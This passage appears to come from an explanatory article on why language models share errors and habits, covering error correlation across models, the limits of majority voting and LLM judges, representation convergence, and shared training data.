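This measure can also rise because models find the same questions hard. Two models that always answer half of the questions correctly and guess blindly among four options on the rest would have a similarity of 0.33, although they share no misconceptions. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The measure that Kim and colleagues used would be at chance level in this example, but it rises if the questions that good models still miss have one especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

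Both studies suggest that models will share more errors as they improve, but they compared stronger models with weaker ones and didn't track changes over time.

### How many opinions are several models worth?

Newer studies find shared errors on other kinds of tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had six leading models judge which of two answers was better. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates.

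If N models have errors of equal variance and every pair has an error correlation of ρ, averaging their answers helps as much as averaging the answers of this many independent models:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

| Models | Task | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 large models | Forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| 6 leading models | Judging answers | 0.44 | 1.9 |
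| 15 small models | Numerical estimates | 0.59 | 1.6 |

By comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical error correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. That range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is only approximate.

Among the judges, leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight model was only 0.07. This suggests that similarly capable models share errors, although the pattern was weaker on a second set of comparisons and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* does not identify the cause. The small models' estimates show that models don't have to be large to share errors. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others, and mistakes in the answer key explained little of the correlation.

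Pairwise correlations can also understate how often every model fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 models in one group were wrong on the same questions, about 3% of the total, which is far more than their pairwise correlations predicted. The excess remained when the group included only one model per company. The excess rests on just 22 questions across two tests, so its exact size is uncertain.

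A majority vote can therefore do worse than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy by voting, while the best single model reached 90.5%. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The paper presents this as a sign that the models collectively "know" the answers, but if each question had four options, 15 random guesses would include the right one 98.7% of the time.

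### Similar representations inside the network

A network turns each input into lists of numbers, called representations, on the way to its output. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that the representations in different models are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. It reports that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between items in a vision model's representations become more similar to those in a language model's. For example, if a vision model places a photograph of a harbour close to one of a beach, a language model tends to place their captions close together too. If the hypothesis is right, models with different training might share errors because they organise information in similar ways.

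The main objection is that larger networks can seem more alike by chance. If researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and keep the best match, there are 100 chances of a lucky match between two 10-layer networks and 2,500 between two 50-layer networks. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the data to measure the scores chance alone would produce. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the correction largely removed the rise in similarity with model size on measures of overall geometry. Larger models were still more alike in which items they placed close together, but not in the distances between those items.

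*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes this as a reason to suspect some of the apparent convergence is spurious. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that when the best match is taken over many layers, correcting it can itself make the trend disappear, so they consider overall convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging towards.

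Even complete convergence between models would not explain why chatbots use the same metaphor. Two models that have both accurately learned how people write should produce the same range of metaphors, rather than the same one every time.

### Shared text and shared teachers

A simpler explanation is that companies train on much of the same web text, so their base models are likely to produce similar answers. Tuning then makes the most likely answers even more common, so models can become more alike without learning from each other. Suppose two base models each compare time to a river 40% of the time and use six other metaphors 10% of the time each. If we take one response from each model, the metaphors match in 22% of pairs. If tuning cubes these probabilities and rescales them, as typicality bias could, each model uses the river 91% of the time and the metaphors match in 84% of pairs.

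In *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), Fortier, Chen and West tested where models' favourite comparisons come from. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics in the test. The model still strongly preferred one comparison for most of the topics. Adding a single example with its favourite comparison raised that comparison's share to between 48% and 92%, while adding a single example that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect.

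Their conclusion that SFT can amplify a preference but not introduce one is too strong, because the model learned an implausible metaphor about time from just five to seven copies of it. The experiment also used only one model and a very small training set.

Models from different families shared some common metaphors even before fine-tuning. When the prompt imitated the start of an assistant's reply, base models from the Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families all most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Llama most often compared time to a river, while the other two most often compared it to a thief. They also differed on nostalgia and hope, so training on shared text doesn't make models' metaphors identical. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that pretraining also shapes cognitive biases. When researchers swapped the fine-tuning data between models,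 the patterns of bias still depended more on the pretrained model than on the new data.

Models also learn from one another's output. GPT models wrote some of the training examples for Olmo 3 Instruct. Two companies' models can share a habit because one learnt it from the other or both learnt it from a third. Base models may pick up such habits too. Fortier and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's pretraining data included text resembling assistants' replies. Similar preference data could also make models alike, but Jiang and colleagues could not separate these causes because companies keep their training details secret.

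### Guessing one model's answer from another's

Someone who has seen one chatbot's metaphor for time can guess the idea behind another's, but usually not the wording. When two accurate models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, one model's answer is a good predictor of the other's.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models tend to make the same mistakes. If the two models with 80% accuracy make independent errors, they are both wrong on 4% of questions, and about 2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If they are instead both wrong on 12% of questions, and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, about 9% of the answers they agree on are wrong, even though each model is still 80% accurate.

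The same problem affects language models that grade other models. In one test by Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen2.5 model judged 71% of a small Qwen2.5 model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. But the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version with known answers, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

Shared judgments can also affect job applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the others could not rely on another employer to correct the first one's mistake.

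Models that make similar errors on test questions may still behave differently in other ways. For example, leading models with similar reasoning scores differed widely in how well they resisted a user's false premise. Most of these studies also compare single answers, so they provide little evidence about whether two agents would take the same actions over a long task.
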